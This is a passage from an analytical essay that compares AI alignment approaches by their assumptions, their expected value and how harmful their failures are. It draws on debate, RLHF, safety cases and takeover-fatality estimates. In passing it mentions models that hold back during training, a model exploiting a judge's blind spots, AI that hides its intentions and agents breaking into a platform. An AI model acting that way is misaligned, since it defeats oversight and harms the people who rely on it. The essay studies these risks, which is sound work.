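Shimi's example for closedness is the *side-channel attack*, in which an attacker learns a secret from something the designers left out of their description, such as how much power a processor uses. Blinding a QKD detector exploits a similar omission. The checklist helps people decide where to look for a proposal's missing assumptions, though it doesn't identify them. For approach A, checking closedness means asking whether the model can find out which judge is on duty and tailor its answers to that judge's blind spots.

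Using formal methods to write an argument that a computer can check exposes steps that don't follow, but it doesn't test whether the premises are true. Someone warned about this in the thread where fvncc later proposed a table of assumptions.

Deliberately breaking verified code does help to reveal what its specification leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues turned off IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. This proved that the specification didn't require the protection. They then built a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the program still passes. For three functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that passed. Their full set of tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

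Buhl and colleagues suggest doing something comparable for AI by deliberately creating models that hold back during training and seeing whether the countermeasures work on them. Such tests can check only for failures that somebody has thought to create.

### Do both approaches acquire the same assumptions?

A defender of the subset claim can reply that every approach has to be built. If building A and B adds the same assumptions to both, their order doesn't change.

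This is correct when the assumptions really are the same. Suppose both approaches need the hospital's network to deliver answers to the right patient, and it has an independent 50% chance of doing so. A's chance of success falls from 60% to 30% and B's from 40% to 20%. A's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, but it can't become negative. This holds even without independence, because a network failure removes the same situations from both success sets.

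The assumptions don't have to be identical, as long as everything A needs in order to be built is in place whenever B works. For example, B may need a more reliable network than A does, or extra components that A doesn't have.

The reply fails if A has a component of its own, such as the gate. It can also fail if each approach has its own version of the same component. Suppose A and B run on different software, written by different teams, and each program has an independent 80% chance of having no serious bug. A's chance of success is then 48% and B's is 32%. A is still ahead, but there is now a 6.4% chance that only B works, so A is no longer ahead under every prior. If A's software had only a 50% chance of having no serious bug, A's chance of success would fall to 30%, below B's 32%. Both lists would include "the software works", but it would refer to different software on each. Similarly,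 "the network is reliable" would mean one thing for Chapar and another for a system that resends lost messages.

Developers have had years to find and fix RLHF's practical problems but have far less practice with debate, so an implementation of debate is probably less likely to work than one of RLHF.

The reply is most convincing when A is B with a part removed, because the remaining parts then work as they did in B, unless they depended on the missing one. It is least convincing when A replaces the part with something else, as QKD replaces a hard calculation with light sources and detectors.

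Debate and RLHF fall between these cases. A company could run an RLHF-trained model in Buhl and colleagues' offline data centre, and both approaches would then share the assumptions about security and resets. As with debate, models trained with RLHF can hold back during training, and RLHF commonly uses a model that imitates human raters. Even in the same data centre, each approach would still need something the other doesn't, because debate relies on two debaters learning to play well against each other and RLHF relies on people judging whole answers without an opponent's help. We therefore still can't rank the two approaches.

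## What if one approach fails more harmfully than the other?

Even if someone shows that approach A is more likely to succeed than approach B, B may be the better choice, because A may do more harm when it fails. In A, a judge has approved every answer, so patients may act on a bad one without asking anyone else. Patients using B know that nobody has checked the answers, and some will ask a pharmacist before taking an unusual dose.

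Let p be A's chance of success and q be B's. Let G be the value of success, and let L_A and L_B be the losses when A and B fail. An approach's *expected value* is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

A: pG − (1 − p)L_A

B: qG − (1 − q)L_B

Rearranging these shows that B has the higher expected value when

(1 − p)L_A > (p − q)G + (1 − q)L_B.

The left side is the expected loss from A's failures. The right side is the value lost because B succeeds less often, plus the expected loss from B's failures. If both failures cause the same loss L, the condition becomes 0 > (p − q)(G + L), which is never true if p is at least q, so the approach with the higher chance of success is better.

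The approach more likely to succeed may not be the better choice if its failure would do more harm. Under the prior that gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, and with the gain from success (G) and the loss if B fails (L_B) both equal to 1, B is better when 0.4 × L_A is more than 0.2 + 0.6. This means A's failure has to be more than twice as bad as B's. The optimist and the pessimist have different thresholds.

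| | A's chance | B's chance | B is better if A's failure is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 81% | 2.8 times as bad |
| Prior in between | 60% | 40% | 2 times as bad |
| Pessimist | 30% | 6% | 1.7 times as bad |

If A's failure is 2.5 times as bad as B's, the optimist should choose A and the other two should choose B, although all three think A is more likely to succeed.

### A version that includes harm

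Two further conditions restore the agreement: A's success must be worth at least as much as B's, and A's failure must be no worse than B's. If A also works in every situation where B works, then A's expected value is at least as high as B's under every prior, as long as any success is better than any failure.

The proof needs only three kinds of situation, because B never works alone. If both approaches work, A's outcome is at least as good because its success is worth at least as much. If only A works, a success beats a failure. If both fail, A's failure costs no more. A prior only decides how much weight each situation gets, so it can't put B ahead. In symbols, with G_A and G_B for the values of success, A's lead in expected value is

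q(G_A − G_B) + (p − q)(G_A + L_B) + (1 − p)(L_B − L_A),

and none of the three terms can be negative.

If the harm from failure varies between situations, the approaches have to be compared in each situation where both fail, because comparing their average failures can be misleading. Setting aside how much patients trust the answers, suppose the company in B keeps checking a sample after release. A fails only when the judges are unreliable, so they won't notice the failure. B fails then too, but it also fails when the judges are reliable and trained behaviour doesn't carry over, which the judges soon notice. If an unnoticed failure does 10 units of harm and a noticed one does 1, A's failures do 10 on average and B's do 7. B's average is lower only because B also has mild failures in situations where A works. A still has the higher expected value, at −3.4 against −3.8.

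Patients who trust approved answers too much are an exception, because they make A's failure worse in a situation where B also fails. One such situation is enough to invalidate the ranking, just as it is when only success counts.

### Failures that people can still correct

Many failures do little harm if somebody notices them early. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm if people notice it in time and 20 units if they don't. If people notice 95% of an approach's failures in time, the average failure does 1.95 units of harm. If they notice only 80%, it does 4.8. The approach with the higher detection rate can therefore do less harm on average even if its chance of success is 20 percentage points lower.

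It also matters which errors people notice. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every mistake, but they mention another possible argument, that training catches the most severe errors and leaves only minor ones. If two models each give one wrong answer in 1,000, the one that gets medication doses wrong can do much more harm than the one that gets opening hours wrong.

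Noticing a failure helps most if people can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew of three died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component and traced the fire to a probable cause in the wiring, and NASA later landed crews on the moon in six of seven attempts. When a model misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

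Retraining may also remove the milder failures and leave the worst ones. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* expects people to gradually eliminate the other failures until only AI systems that patiently hide their intentions are left. The average remaining failure would then be worse than before. That alone is no reason to leave the visible failures uncorrected, just as B's milder average was no reason to prefer B.

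### When a goal is almost right

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI could do more harm as its goals get closer to human values. An AI that aimed only to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to fill the universe with beings similar to humans. An AI with nearly correct goals might create such beings on that scale and get something important wrong.

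In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but a sign error makes it produce as little of that as possible. In a slightly more realistic one, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik compares this to a 2016 email. An aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether a security warning was genuine. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

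In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) responds to the same worry by arguing that an AI should be far removed from any design that could lead to something worse than everyone's quick death. An AI that contains a full description of human values is close to one that works against them, since a reversed sign in its goals could turn one into the other. Anyone who wants to blackmail the AI could also use the description to find the most effective threat. Designers could add a decoy, a harmless event that the AI rates as the worst possible outcome, so that an AI with a reversed sign would only produce that event. But Yudkowsky expects the AI to remove the decoy, since the event would be a danger only because the AI's goals mention it.

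His preferred solution is an AI for limited tasks that avoids any large effect its operators haven't approved. Such an AI never needs information about which outcomes people consider worse than death. If it learns from labelled examples, people can give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". This doesn't protect against ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it after a simple error.

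Worley ranked value learning as the safest of three approaches, but he considered only whether an approach fails. Yudkowsky's principle is that developers of early systems should *not* aim at learning human values in general, because of how badly that could fail. Suppose value learning has a 60% chance of success and a limited design has 40%, and that under either approach success is worth 1 and an ordinary failure is worth −1. Suppose also that a near miss is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary failure and that only value learning can produce one. The limited design is then better if more than about one in 1,000 of value learning's failures are near misses, and nobody has a good way to estimate a proportion that small.

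Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI with a distorted idea of happiness might still know to avoid torture, while an AI that makes paperclips might run simulations of suffering minds if they were useful to it. A reader of the forum post *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* asked for a more realistic example than Tomasik's two, one that could plausibly result from doing 95% of the necessary alignment research. Still, guarding against the worst outcomes may take little effort. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that it is easier to avoid a set of outcomes than to reach one highly specific one. For example, giving two kinds of disaster the same label is very easy.

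### Failures that safety measures postpone

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that some safety measures make failure worse by delaying it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't stop her from falling, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

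1. AI will eventually fail badly, for instance by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. In the formula above, if both approaches are certain to fail, p and q are zero and the condition for preferring B becomes L_A > L_B, so only the severity of failure matters. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. It is stronger for AI, where safety work can make a product possible. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* quotes Ben Garfinkel's example of a cleaning robot, which nobody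 would want to use until researchers had solved what is essentially an alignment problem.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control while destruction doesn't. AI might help make AI safer, but danger would still sometimes outpace safety.

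These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain, and the argument weakens quickly without certainty. Suppose a measure prevents failure for good with probability s, and otherwise delays it until it is k times as bad. If success is worth 1 and an early failure costs 1, the measure is worthwhile when

k < (1 + s)/(1 − s).

The later failure may be up to 1.5 times as bad if s is 20%, three times as bad if s is 50%, and 19 times as bad if s is 90%. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that the harm may grow without limit, so k may exceed any of these figures.

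Other critics accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under a climber. The reply is that harm is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that nobody can bring back the dead. But Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures can both prevent failure and limit the damage. Handles in the rock make a fall less likely, and a falling climber can grab them to slow down, so she may fall from higher up and still be hurt less. The offline data centre in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is a bit like this, because it limits what a more capable model can reach if it fails.

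The third group of critics objects to looking only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI failures, unlike these attacks, may not be independent. If AI seems safe, it may attract more money, and the final catastrophe may come sooner.

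A small disaster may also prevent a large one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a case in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the disaster never happens, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use any accident or near-accident to win support for a ban on dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one also prevents its direct harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

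People may not learn much from disasters. *AI Survival Stories* notes that nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors, but that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and the devices that cause it have not been systematically banned. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. They add that any AI disaster people survive will probably come from a fairly weak system, and that companies may present better AI as the remedy. The blog post *Warning shots* argues that no deadly accident is necessary, because people can understand the danger beforehand and less harmful incidents also draw attention to it. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face.

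One reader on a forum made the simpler objection that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne overlook the main safety measure under discussion, which is to pause or halt AI development. The third premise is false for a pause, because a pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful. Another reader remarked that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If so, better methods may do little to speed them up.

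By this argument, comparing approaches also means asking how powerful AI will be when each one fails. Approach E gives the judges AI assistants, so it keeps working even after AI can mislead unaided doctors. If the assistants eventually fail, hospitals may by then rely on the system for far more than answering questions.

### Leventov's proposal

Some researchers choose what to work on by multiplying how neglected a problem is, how much good a solution would do and how solvable it is. In *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, Leventov proposes adding another factor, the risk that an agenda does harm if it succeeds. He was responding to a list of research ideas from the company AE Studio, one of which was to train AI on signals from people's brains. He thinks this could lead an AI to manipulate the signal itself. He is also wary of interpretability, and links to four posts about its dangers. He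 cites the writer Nassim Taleb's advice to make many bets but limit how much each can lose.

A commenter under a copy of the post illustrated the effect with a model by the research organization Rethink Priorities. Under its placeholder figures, a large project against AI misalignment has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of making extinction more likely. When the model includes various kinds of risk aversion, nearly all of its estimates for the project are negative.

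Leventov's extra factor requires an estimate of the harm, so it doesn't give a ranking that holds under every prior. It is most useful when the conditions of the repaired claim fail. When they hold, A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every situation, so risk aversion doesn't change the ranking.

### If every failure means extinction

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the view that AI safety allows no second chances. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers had to choose between two ways of jumping, and any crash would kill them all, they should pick the one less likely to crash.

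Likewise, if every failure of an alignment approach means extinction, L_A equals L_B and the approach with the higher chance of success is better, whatever value one gives to success. Worley's premise that there is little between catastrophe and enormous benefit leads to the same result. If A has the higher chance of success, it is enough that B's failures are as bad as possible, because A's then can't be worse. The premise also defeats the argument about postponed failure, because if an early failure would kill everyone, a later one is no worse and people gain the years in between.

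The premise doesn't fit the medical example, where a failure may mean anything from a missing answer to many deaths. It also doesn't fit most failures in Buhl and colleagues' data centre example, since a faked result does little damage if a colleague catches it. Assuming the worst about every error is cautious when a company assesses one system, but not when it compares two, because the assumption hides any difference in how harmful their failures are.

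The premise fits better if failure means that misaligned AI takes over the world, but people disagree about how well it fits. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by less than a billionth, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare them.

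John Clark Levin expects an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks people would fight back if AI began to make the earth uninhabitable, and that it would then either lose or exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a proportion in the middle.

Greenblatt and Levin both doubt that their disagreement should affect what most people do. Even if everybody survived a takeover, humanity would have lost control of its future, and someone who cares mainly about the long term may see little difference between that and extinction. For such a person, failure is about equally bad under either approach, provided it always ends in takeover and is never worse than extinction. The second condition may not hold. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*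 (2017) argues that suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

### Successes of unequal value

The value of success can differ as well. Suppose one approach is to build a narrow tool that only warns of dangerous drug combinations, and the other is to build a general medical assistant. The tool needs fewer assumptions and has a 60% chance of success, while the assistant has a 40% chance. If the tool's success is worth 1 unit and either failure does 1 unit of harm, the assistant is better if its success is worth more than 2 units. If either failure does 10 units of harm, the assistant's success has to be worth more than 6.5. The more harmful failure is, the harder it is for a more valuable success to make up for a lower chance of success. An extreme case is the 2010-level AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which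 would be safe but far less valuable than newer systems.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines the same question for humanity's future as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's counterexample is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but would permanently make civilization 5% less valuable. The change in expected value is the sum of two effects:

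(change in chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (old value) + (new chance) × (change in value).

If the old value is 1, this comes to 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Following Bostrom's rule would mean choosing the world government even though it makes things worse.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value. That might be so because any reasonably good civilization would gradually reach a nearly ideal state, or because there is a limit to how good the future can be and many different societies would come close to it. Forethought finds neither argument sufficient. For example, a dictator who ruled forever could make society almost anything between terrible and ideal, and might never care about what is morally best.

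An alignment approach can therefore achieve its aim and still leave much of the possible value unrealized. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in their faults. If approach A fixes an AI's values at the start and approach B lets people revise them later, B's success may be worth more than A's. We can't judge that difference from the fact that A needs fewer assumptions.
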